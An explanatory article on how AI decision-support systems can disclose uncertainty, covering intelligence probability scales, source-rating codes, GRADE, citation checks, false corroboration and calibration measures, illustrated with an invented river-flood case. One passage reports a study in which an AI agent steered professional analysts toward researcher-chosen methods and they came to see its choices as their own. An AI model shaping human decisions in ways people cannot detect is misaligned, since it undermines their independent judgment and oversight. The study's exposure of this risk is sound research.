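# Disclosing uncertainty in AI recommendations

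## What it means for a recommendation to disclose its uncertainty

Decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person remains responsible for making. Examples include programs that advise a town to close a road before a flood, flag a hospital patient for a doctor's attention, or draft an assessment for a minister. Some of these systems give only the advice, while others add an account of what it is based on: how good the sources are, how likely the prediction is to come true, what the system assumes, what information it lacks, and how far ahead the prediction reaches. A disclosure record is the set of fields that carries this account along with a recommendation.

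People need such a record because they have delegated part of their work to someone or something else. In *AI and Expertise*, an essay published by the CIA, Martin describes intelligence as this kind of delegation: decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and to interpret it for them. A road officer who relies on a flood system does the same on a smaller scale. She cannot watch every river gauge overnight, but she is still responsible for the road.

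### The river road

The following example is invented. At 06:00 a flood system sends the duty officer of a river town one line:

> Close the river road.

With a disclosure record, the same advice looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Close the river road |
| Forecast | River level of 4.18 m at 18:00; the danger mark is 4.0 m |
| Likelihood | 70% chance of passing the danger mark |
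| Analytic confidence | Moderate |
| Source quality | Gauge at the road and rainfall radar working normally, data to 06:00 |
| Missing information | No data from one upstream gauge since 03:00 |
| Assumption | The dam's release stays unchanged |
| Prediction horizon | 12 hours |

The same advice to close the road can follow from very different probabilities of flooding. Suppose closing the road costs the town C in diverted traffic and lost trade, and leaving it open costs L if the river floods it. If the probability of flooding is p, leaving the road open costs p × L on average, so closing it is cheaper whenever p exceeds C/L. If L is ten times C, a well-designed system will advise closure at any probability above 10%. An officer who receives only the advice cannot distinguish a 12% chance of flooding from a 95% chance, and the difference matters for decisions the system was not built to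 make, such as whether to evacuate the houses by the bridge.

She also cannot tell that the advice has gone out of date. If the dam operator rings at 07:00 to announce a larger release, she can see at once from the entry under "assumption" that the forecast is now probably too low. Without that entry, she would have to know how the system works to realize this.

Readers also need to see the forecast level and the likelihood together. The forecast of 4.18 m is only 0.18 m above the danger mark, and a 70% chance of passing the mark implies considerable spread around that figure. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.34 m, so the river has roughly a two in three chance of being between 3.84 m and 4.52 m. Someone who saw only "4.18 m" would think the forecast was precise to within a few centimetres.

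### Ignorance and chance

Some of the uncertainty in the river forecast is about facts that already exist, such as the river's level upstream, which a crew could go and measure. The rest is about things like rain that has not fallen yet, and no measurement at 06:00 will settle how much will fall. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information could reduce it, and aleatory if not.

*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) makes a similar distinction. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped establish analysis at the CIA, opens the essay with an officer briefing on a newly photographed foreign airfield. The length of the runway is a fact, because the camera recorded it. The officer's statement that the field is "almost certainly" military is an estimate. The question has an answer, but his evidence is circumstantial and takes him about 90 percent of the way to that conclusion.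 He then adds that the foreign government will probably lengthen the runway. Kent writes that "no man alive can know" this, because the government may not have decided.

Someone waiting for a government to make a decision, or for a dam operator to choose the afternoon's release, has nothing yet to find out. The choice isn't random like a roll of dice, but the effect on the person waiting is much the same. The boundary between what can and can't yet be found out also moves over time. By 17:00, most of the rain will have fallen and the gauges will have measured it.

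A single probability can conceal the fact that obtainable information is missing, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the silent gauge would show the upstream river rising fast, which would make the chance of passing the danger mark 90%, and a 40% chance that it would show a steady river, which would make it 40%. The forecast is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. That is the right figure on present knowledge, but a phone call from someone standing beside the gauge would change it to 90% or 40%. The forecast might also have been 70% if every gauge had been working and only the coming rain had been in doubt, but then no phone call would have changed it.

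### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Those two forecasts have the same likelihood, which is the stated probability that a claim is true or an event will happen. They differ in analytic confidence, a rating of how solid the basis for that likelihood is, usually given as high, moderate or low. The US National Intelligence Council reserves "high" for judgments based on high-quality information or for questions whose nature allows a solid answer, and uses "low" when the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

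The officer on the river needs to know both the likelihood and the analytic confidence. The likelihood bears on whether to close the road, and the analytic confidence bears on whether to spend half an hour finding out more first. A high likelihood can have a poor basis, while an estimate of 50% can be well founded, as it is for a fair coin, where further study wouldn't change the odds.

In research on AI, "confidence" normally means the probability of being right that a system attaches to its own answer, in numbers or in words. "Stated confidence" is a safer name for this probability, because intelligence analysts call it likelihood and use "confidence" for their judgment of the evidence. An engineer who builds a screen that displays "confidence: 70%" could therefore mean a 70% chance of flooding, while an officer with a background in intelligence would read it as a rating of the evidence.

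### Kent and the odds behind the words

Kent came to the subject after an embarrassing episode in 1951. That March, his office issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had debated and approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end.

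Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to match the words to numbers. Their first chart gave each of eleven phrases its own odds. They dropped it because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and no reader would pick them up from the words. Their second chart started from the numbers and had five steps: "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6; "probable" for 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" for 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" for 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" for 7%, give or take 5. "Possible" was not on the scale because Kent wanted to keep it, without any adjective, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and to which nobody could honestly assign odds.

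The colleagues who resisted, whom Kent called the poets, had two arguments worth keeping. They argued that artificial definitions give language a "bogus precision" that the evidence does not warrant, and that many readers are also poets and will miss fine gradations of meaning however carefully the writer makes them. Kent accepted the second point and deplored it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions.

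Kent also noticed a fault in his chart. It labels a 30% chance of something grave "improbable" or "unlikely", so the reader relaxes even though the chance is highly significant. In the river example, a 30% forecast would be labelled "unlikely" even though the cost calculation above still favored closing the road. Numbers avoid this problem, but they look more exact than they are.

He never got his agreed vocabulary. The CIA's later note on the essay records that Kent's attempt to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

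### Directive 203

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the eventual adoption of a fixed scale to a much larger failure, the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress responded in 2004 by ordering, by statute, the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has since received technical amendments on training and on the official who hears analysts' complaints. It applies to all US intelligence agencies and contains nine "tradecraft standards", four of which are closely relevant to a disclosure record.

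Analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality. The directive lists accuracy, completeness, possible deception, the age of the information and whether it is still current, and the source's access, motives, bias and expertise. It also strongly encourages a summary assessing the sources as a whole and explaining which matter most. (Grading individual reports by letter and number, as in the Admiralty code, is an older practice.) The river record barely meets this standard, because it lists two working instruments without indicating how much the forecast depends on each.

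The analyst should state how likely an event is and how confident she is in the basis for that judgment, and explain both. "Moderate" alone is not enough. The explanation should cover the causes of the uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or stale information, and how they affect the analysis. Where appropriate, it should also name indicators that would raise or lower the uncertainty. In the flood case, one indicator is the upstream gauge coming back online.

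Under the third standard, analysts should separate information from assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". An analyst should state them when an argument depends on them or when they fill an important gap in the information, and should explain how the judgment would be affected if they were wrong. The river record doesn't meet this last requirement, because it names the dam's release but doesn't show whether a larger release would add two centimetres or forty.

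Timing is part of the standard on accuracy, which calls for clear statements of the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome so that people can check them later. "The river will probably flood" can never be proved wrong because it gives no date. "A 70% chance of passing 4.0 m by 18:00" can be tallied with other 70% forecasts, which is the only way to test calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

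For likelihood in words, analysts must choose from one of two parallel sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

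The river's 70% is "likely" or "probable" on the directive's scale, but so are 56% and 79%, which is a good reason to keep the number as well as the word in a disclosure record. Neighbouring ranges share their end points, so exactly 80% fits two labels. The scale also stops at 1% and 99% and has no word for certainty. Kent would have called 85% "probable", while it is "highly probable" in the directive, so readers need to know which list the writer used to know exactly what a word means.

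The directive also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. If an analyst wrote "We have moderate confidence that the river will probably pass the danger mark", a reader could easily take "moderate" and "probably" as two hedges on one claim and mark the chance down twice. The analyst should instead use two sentences: "The river will probably pass the danger mark by 18:00. Our confidence in this assessment is moderate, because one upstream gauge has sent no data since 03:00." The second sentence has room for a reason, which is arguably the greater benefit of the rule. However, the directive has a table for likelihood but none for confidence, so two agencies could both follow it and mean different things by "moderate".

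US intelligence agencies assess and do not recommend policy, so the directive does not cover how to weigh the consequences of a decision. A decision-support system that follows these standards needs to disclose that as well. For example, a flood system that advises closing a road at a 70% chance of flooding should also state how it weighed the harm of an unnecessary closure against the harm of leaving a flooded road open.

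### When software writes the assessment

According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA's deputy director announced in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to create an intelligence report without human involvement, possibly the first of its kind. Directive 203 does not mention such tools. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, thinks its requirement to describe "methodologies" could cover them, but an analyst may not know at what stage a tool has already sorted or summarised the material. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that US sourcing standards now cover how officers should cite AI-generated reports, but The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* still lists as an open question what level of confidence should accompany a machine-generated finding.

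When a language model drafts the text, readers can't judge the evidence by how well the text is written, because a model can turn four agreeing reports or one doubtful one into the same confident paragraph. Human analysts can also write smoothly on thin evidence, but the chairman who read "serious possibility" could ask Kent what he had meant, and Kent could ask his board. A reader can ask a model a follow-up question too, but the reply will be newly generated text that is not guaranteed to match whatever produced the first answer.

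McMahon's response is to build the analyst's obligations into the tool. The tool should cite the documents it used, mark any text it copies word for word, and separate facts from characterisations. In his example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy run red lights and drive the wrong way up a one-way street. Saying that he drove "evasively" is already an interpretation of the team's report. A tool that meets the directive would give the observed facts, then offer evasion as an interpretation and cite a source for why such driving suggests it. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise that interpretation. McMahon derives these requirements from the directive's text and does not show that any tool meets them.

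He would also amend the directive so that analysts who use generative AI must rely on independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. There would then be a person to question, but that person's judgment may not be very independent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts evaluated a fictional farm programme with the help of an AI agent. At each step, the agent favoured one of two defensible methods, which the researchers had picked at random. The analysts went along with the agent on almost all of their choices, and about half of those surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own idea than the AI's. An analyst in that position could sincerely explain a judgment that had largely been determined by the researchers' random selection.

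The alternative is to keep a record of the reasoning itself. Two practitioners, sixty years apart, complained that caveats and reasoning get separated from the conclusions they support. Kent's office once had to produce tables of weapons that did not yet exist. It feared that the tables would be separated from the pages of warnings, so it overprinted them in red with a notice that they rested on assumptions stated elsewhere and that nobody should use them without the cautionary text. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed still "do not travel with the document". It proposes that AI tools record each step as the work proceeds, in a log that others can search and audit. This is an opinion piece, and a log is useful only if its entries are informative. If a system writes "moderate" in the confidence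 field only because the field must be filled, the user learns nothing about how uncertain the recommendation is.

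## Rating and showing the quality of sources

The river record described its gauge and radar as "working normally". From this, the duty officer can tell that the instruments are switched on, but not how often their readings are right. Directive 203 lets analysts decide how to describe the quality of a source. Intelligence services and doctors have developed more definite schemes. The Admiralty code grades each intelligence report as it comes in, while GRADE, a method from medicine, grades all the evidence on a question together.

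### The Admiralty code

NATO still uses a code for rating intelligence reports that British naval intelligence devised around the time of the Second World War. A rater gives each report a letter for source reliability (the source's track record) and a number for information credibility (how believable the report itself is).

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
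| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Suppose a resident phones the town to say that water is already over the river road at the mill. The rater first gives the caller a B, because most of his earlier flood reports were right. She then rates the claim without considering who made it. Nobody else has reported water at the mill, but the nearest gauge is rising and the mill stands at the lowest point of the road, so she judges the claim "probably true" and sends the report on as B2. If a council camera then shows the water, she can change the rating to B1.

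In the Admiralty code, F means that a source's reliability cannot be judged, and 6 means that the accuracy of the information cannot be judged. A first-time caller gets an F even if he is honest. A program that converted the letters A to F into scores from 6 to 1 would rank him below a proven liar, who gets an E.

The number scale is also awkward for surprising information. ETURWG, a working group on representing uncertainty, has circulated rating definitions that reserve a 5 for information that contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with an "established behaviour pattern". Those are sensible grounds for doubt, but a river about to do something unprecedented will also produce such readings. Rating the only report of a failing dam a 5 would follow the definition, and the town might not be warned as a result.

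### What officers made of the ratings

A rating such as "B2" works only if the reader, who often had no part in choosing it, understands it roughly as the rater meant it. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested this on 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He asked them to estimate the chances in 100 that a report was true, given its rating, and repeated the exercise two weeks later.

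The captains mostly agreed on the order of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5. When Samet ranked the combinations by each captain's probabilities, the correlation between two captains' rankings averaged 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the captains disagreed widely about the probabilities. They put "fairly reliable", shown without a credibility rating, anywhere from 40% to 80%, and gave the same range for "possibly true" shown without a letter. Their average for "completely reliable" was only 86%. The code is therefore useful for sorting reports, but it is a poor input to calculations that need a probability.

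The Army manual required officers to judge reliability and credibility independently, as ETURWG's definitions also do. Samet asked the captains to imagine that a computer fault had erased one of the two ratings and to guess it from the other. Ten of them did not treat the remaining rating as a clue. The other 27 expected the two to match, so that a reliability rating of C most likely went with a credibility rating of 3. They also treated F, the rating for a source whose reliability cannot be judged, as a bad mark, and thought it more than twice as likely to go with "improbable" as with "confirmed". When asked directly, 24 of the 37 captains said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

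Samet counts only the ten as following the manual, which seems harsh. Even when source and report are judged on separate grounds, the letters and numbers ought to rise and fall together over a year, because a source who is usually right will usually send credible reports. Ratings from an Army field exercise, which Samet recounts, are more worrying. Fewer than half of the reports carried any rating. Of those that did, 87% had matching letters and numbers (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2, so the ratings did very little to distinguish one report from another. Raters may have seen B2 as the safe choice because it let them vouch for a report while leaving some room for it to be wrong.

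Even with training, officers on another intelligence course disagreed with the instructors' answer about one time in seven when rating reliability and about half the time when rating credibility. A flow chart of simple questions made no difference.

When the reliability letter and the credibility number conflicted, Samet's captains gave more weight to the number. A drop of one step in credibility lowered their probabilities about as much as a drop of two steps in reliability. Fifty years later, in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) presented similar conflicts to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 people outside the profession. Analysts rated an A5 report (excellent source, improbable content) as more trustworthy than an E1 report (unreliable source, confirmed content), but they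 rated the E1 report as more likely to be accurate. The difference in accuracy ratings was small and did not appear in milder conflicts such as A3 against C1, so Samet's two-to-one weighting may not apply generally. Still, a designer who labels a field "trustworthiness" should expect readers to think mainly about the source.

Kelly and colleagues also asked people for several of the ratings twice to see how consistent they were. Answers were most consistent when the letter and number differed moderately, and less consistent when they matched exactly or conflicted completely. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found the most consistency when the two matched, but Kelly and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's scoring formula produced that result. So it isn't settled which combinations readers rate least consistently.

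Samet proposed replacing the pair with a single number, the report's likelihood of being true, based on everything known, including the source's measured track record. Twenty-one of his captains also wanted a single scale. A single number is clearly better for calculation, but it discloses less, because a report can deserve 40% either when the caller is often wrong or when a reliable caller contradicts the gauge. In the first case the officer should look for a better witness, and in the second she should have someone inspect the gauge. A disclosure record can include both the number and the two ratings that explain it.

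Computers make it much easier to keep a source's track record. If staff have checked a gauge by hand 200 times and found it within 5 cm on 188 of them, its reliability is 94%, which is more precise than "usually reliable". But suppose only 20 of those checks were made in high water, and they included 10 of the 12 misses. The gauge is then right about 99% of the time in ordinary conditions and half the time in a flood. The 94% average is correct, but it would mislead a duty officer who needs to know how reliable the gauge is in a flood.

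### GRADE

In medicine, the usual question is how far to trust a whole set of studies, and many guideline panels answer it using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Panels rate the evidence for each outcome separately, even when it comes from the same trials. For example, the evidence that a drug reduces pain gets one rating and the evidence that it prevents death gets another.

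The rating is one of four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low. High means that the panel is very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and very low means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens to patients without assigning treatments, usually starts at low. The panel then takes off levels for any of five problems:

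- flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that disagree from study to study without explanation
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too little data to pin the effect down
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

It can also add levels, mostly to observational evidence, when the effect is very large, when larger doses produce larger effects, or when the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

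In an invented example, four randomised trials suggest that a drug eases back pain, so a panel starts by rating the certainty of the evidence as high. The patients knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own pain, which could easily have biased their answers, so the panel lowers the rating by one level. The combined estimate is also compatible with anything from a welcome improvement to none, and the panel lowers the rating by another level, to low. Because the panel writes both reasons beside the rating, a doctor who disagrees about the self-reported pain can see that this concern lowered it by one level.

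GRADE's "certainty" is similar to analytic confidence, and the panel reports the size of the effect separately. The panel also rates certainty apart from the strength of its recommendation, since it may strongly recommend a cheap and harmless precaution on weak evidence.

GRADE still requires judgment. Two panels can look at the same trials and disagree about whether a flaw should lower the rating by one level or two, but GRADE gives them a place to record the disagreement. It also can't be applied to a single document, so an AI system that has retrieved one trial and hasn't searched for the others cannot give a GRADE rating. If it prints "high certainty" beside the result, it may have copied the phrase from a guideline about another outcome.

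### How an AI system attaches its sources

*The Role of Meta-Information in C2 Decision-Support Systems* (Pfautz, Roth and colleagues, 2006) found that decision-support systems at the time too often displayed the age, source and uncertainty of reports badly or left them out. The paper drew on studies of how people make decisions in military command and in fighting wildfires. Those people reasoned constantly about these qualifiers, which the paper calls meta-information. For example, a platoon commander would want to know the age of a report of fallen power lines before sending large vehicles down the road.

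Assistants built on language models commonly attach links to their answers. Usually, software first splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input with a label on each. The model puts these labels after claims in its answer, and the software turns them into links.

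The links show which passages the model was given, but they don't prove that its claim came from them. The model may have produced the sentence from patterns learned in training and then cited the closest passage. Some systems are designed to draft the answer first and then search for passages to attach. Because that search looks for similar text, it can attach a passage that contradicts the claim. For example, it could cite "the road did not flood at 4.1 m" for the claim "the road flooded at 4.1 m".

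A citation can fail in four ways, and each needs a different check.

| Failure | Example on the river road | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A reference to a council flood survey that nobody wrote | Look the document up |
| It exists but does not support the claim | A real survey that covers a different road | Read the cited passage against the claim |
| It supports the claim but is weak | An anonymous comment under a news story | Rate the source |
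| It was good but is out of date | A survey from before the council raised the road | Compare its date with later changes |

A model is most likely to invent references when it writes a bibliography from memory, because its training equips it to produce plausible authors and titles. Retrieval makes invented references rarer because the software builds the links from documents it holds, but it does not protect against the other three failures. A similarity search may rank the anonymous comment above an engineer's report, or an old survey above the new one, because it matches the officer's question more closely. A publication date beside the link would help, but a page published this morning can repeat figures from years ago, so the record also needs the data time, the moment up to which the underlying data are current.

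### Measuring whether citations hold up

Researchers test cited answers with two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Imagine an answer about the river road with five factual statements and six citations:

| Statement | Citations attached | Citations that support it |
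|---|---|---|
| The road floods at 4.0 m | 2 | 2 |
| The gauge stands beside the bridge | 1 | 1 |
| The last flood was in March | 1 | 0 |
| The diversion adds 20 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| The dam can hold back the peak | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five statements are fully supported (one good citation is enough for the statement about the diversion), so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. A system that cited a source only for its safest sentence and left nine others uncited would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. A system that attached ten links to every sentence would probably raise its recall, but it would lower its precision and try the reader's patience.

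Both measures only compare a statement with a passage. If the anonymous comment claims that the dam can hold back the peak, an answer that repeats the claim and links to the comment gets a perfect score. High scores rule out the first two failures in the earlier table, but not the weak source or the outdated one. The measures also don't account for documents that the system found but left out, such as an engineer's report that contradicts the comment.

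To audit a system, testers collect its answers to a set of questions, split each answer into statements, and open the citations to judge whether they support each statement. The reported accuracy depends heavily on whether the testers count statements or whole answers. Suppose that 90% of a system's statements have proper support, that each answer contains ten statements, and that errors fall independently. Then only about 35% of the answers (0.9 to the power of 10) will be free of unsupported statements. From the same results, one newspaper could report that the system's sourcing is 90% accurate and another that about 65% of its answers contain a sourcing error.

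Opening thousands of links is slow, so testers may use a second language model to judge whether the sources support the statements, but that model also makes mistakes. The judge might wrongly reject 5% of supported statements and wrongly accept 20% of unsupported ones. If 900 of 1,000 statements were supported, it would accept 855 of them and 20 of the other 100. Its estimate of the supported share would be 87.5%, close to the true 90%, but 45 of the 125 statements it flagged would be supported. Such a judge would be adequate for comparing two systems with a wide gap between them, but annoying as a live warning on an officer's screen, because more than a third of the warnings would be false.

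### False corroboration

The highest rating on the credibility scale is "confirmed by other sources". Samet asked how a rater should treat a highly improbable item that a few sources all report. The answer depends on whether the sources learned of it independently.

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that water has reached the road, which is odds of 1 to 1. A report then comes in that is three times as likely to arrive if the road is wet as if it is dry. This triples the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second report of the same strength, from someone who looked at the road separately, triples them again to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second report only copies the first, then once the first was out, the copy would have arrived whether the road was wet or dry, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 75%.

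The gap grows quickly with more feeds. Five independent reports of this kind would give odds of 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. One report and four copies of it give 75%, so a system that treats the copies as independent puts the chance of a dry road at 1 in 244 when it should be 1 in 4.

Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that the second source repeats the first. Otherwise it checks the road itself, and reports water 60% of the time if the road is wet and 20% of the time if it is dry. The chance of a second report of water is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on a wet road and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on a dry one. The ratio of these chances is 1.33, compared with 3 for an independent report, so the second report raises the odds only from 3 to 1 (75%) to 4 to 1 (80%). An independent report would have raised them to 9 to 1 (90%). The even chance of copying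 therefore removes two thirds of the gain in probability, because a copy agrees with the first report whether the road is wet or dry.

Systems that merge many feeds are especially prone to this error, and copies are usually hard to recognise. For example, a resident posts that the road is under water, a local news site rewrites the post, a traffic app picks up the news item, and a summarising program condenses both. The flood system then receives four documents with different wording and different publishers. If it records only the publisher of each document, its records don't show that all four came from the same post. Searching by similarity makes the problem worse because it favours passages that repeat the claim in the question. Multiplying the odds, as in the calculation above, is a common way to combine evidence, but it is correct only for independent reports.

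A system can even use its own output as corroboration. If the town's website publishes the system's forecast and the system later retrieves that page, the forecast appears to have a second source.

Sources may also share an error without copying each other. Two gauges of the same make can have the same calibration fault, and two flood models fitted to the same rainfall records will tend to miss the same kind of storm. Removing duplicate text doesn't fix this. It is more useful to record where each item originated, along with the instruments and data behind it, and to count each origin once. A single line in the river record, "Four reports, one known origin", would stop the officer from treating the four reports as confirmation of each other. When the origin isn't recorded, shared mistakes are a good clue. If three reports misspell the name of the mill in the same way, they probably had the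 same author.

### Sources that nobody may name

Some sources have to stay hidden. A police informant could be killed if identified, a hospital has to protect its patients' privacy, and a company that sells traffic data won't publish how it collects the data. A recommendation based on such sources may therefore seem unable to disclose their quality.

The Admiralty code addresses this objection, since "B2" conveys a judgment of the source without naming it. Analysts can do the same for a whole assessment. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* describes a confidence rating that takes account of the underlying information and sources. A supporting statement explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the assessment and, where appropriate, how the analysts could increase their confidence. A flood system could likewise state, without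 revealing its supplier's methods, that its traffic data come from a single commercial supplier, that they cover main roads well and lanes poorly, and that a patrol car could fill the gap.

The reader has to take a rating like this on trust, and a supplier that grades its own data has an obvious reason to be generous. The town can check the rating by logging what the feed reported and what the patrols later found, which requires no access to the supplier's methods. After a few hundred comparisons, it will have measured the feed's reliability independently.

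False corroboration is harder to guard against when reports don't name their sources. Two agencies may each send a B2 report from the same informant, and a reader who sees only the ratings will take them for two witnesses. Using the same code name for the informant in every report would expose the overlap, but many reports under one code name might help an enemy identify the informant. Where that risk is too great, someone cleared to see both sources can compare them and add a line to the record stating how many independent origins the reports have.

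## Checking stated confidence against outcomes

A town can audit the likelihoods in disclosure records by comparing them with what later happens. A single outcome is weak evidence, because an event forecast at 70% should fail to happen about three times in ten. The officer therefore has to compare many forecasts, as a group, with what the river did.

### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated system's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well a system's probabilities separate days when, say, a river passes a given mark from days when it doesn't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the system gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen day when the river passed the mark than to a randomly chosen day when it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

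A system can be well calibrated without separating high-risk cases from low-risk ones, and it can also separate them well while being badly calibrated. If the river passes the road-closure mark on 28% of flood-watch days, a program that prints "28%" every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to close the road. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, imagine dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The AUROC wouldn't change, because the patients would stay in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk would have an estimate too low to justify advanced surgery.

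Milder versions of this happen in practice. Two British models, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test on two million patients in which the models' AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Someone who chose between the models on discrimination alone would have picked the one that selects nearly twice as many men for treatment. Similarly, the rule for closing the river road compares p with C/L, which only makes sense if p is calibrated.

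Poor calibration is easier to fix than an inability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If "90%" forecasts come true 70% of the time, the developers can relabel them "70%". Relabelling cannot help a program that forecasts 28% every day, because its forecasts do not distinguish one day from another.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose the town has kept 100 forecasts (the numbers are invented).

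| Stated probability | Forecasts | River passed the mark | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Here the 10% forecasts lie on the diagonal and the other two groups fall below it, so the system overstates the danger when it gives a medium or high probability.

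Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the forecasts:

> ECE = sum over bins of (forecasts in the bin ÷ all forecasts) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

For the town this is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06, an average gap of six percentage points. The vertical bars mean that ECE ignores the direction of the gap. Subtracting the overall success rate from the average stated confidence shows the overall direction. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* to show that the models they tested were overconfident, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%.

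The town's system used only three probabilities, but most systems produce figures like 63.7%, so somebody has to decide how to group them into bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew reliability diagrams of the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that sets the bins by merging neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

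Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose the system gives 62% on ten days and 68% on ten others, and the river passes the mark on eight of the first ten days and five of the second ten. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%. In separate bins, the 62% forecasts are 18 points too low and the 68% forecasts are 18 points too high.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they hold few forecasts and chance alone produces gaps. Even a perfectly calibrated system will show an average gap of about 11 points in a bin of ten forecasts at 70%. ECE counts gaps in both directions as errors, so they don't cancel. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect on real data by reporting a language model's ECE on random subsets of one dataset. The ECE averaged 0.263 on subsets of 50 cases (with a standard deviation of 0.038) and 0.240 on subsets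 of 500 (with a standard deviation of 0.008). An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of cases and the bins used.

A more serious objection is that a forecaster can lower its ECE by making its forecasts worse. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a program that always prints the base rate gets a perfect score. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a starker case where the true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds, and the forecaster knows them all. If she reports them exactly, every forecast is different, so without binning each one forms its own group. The observed frequency in each group is then either 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least one third. Her ECE is therefore at least one third, whereas it would be close to zero if she said 50% every time.

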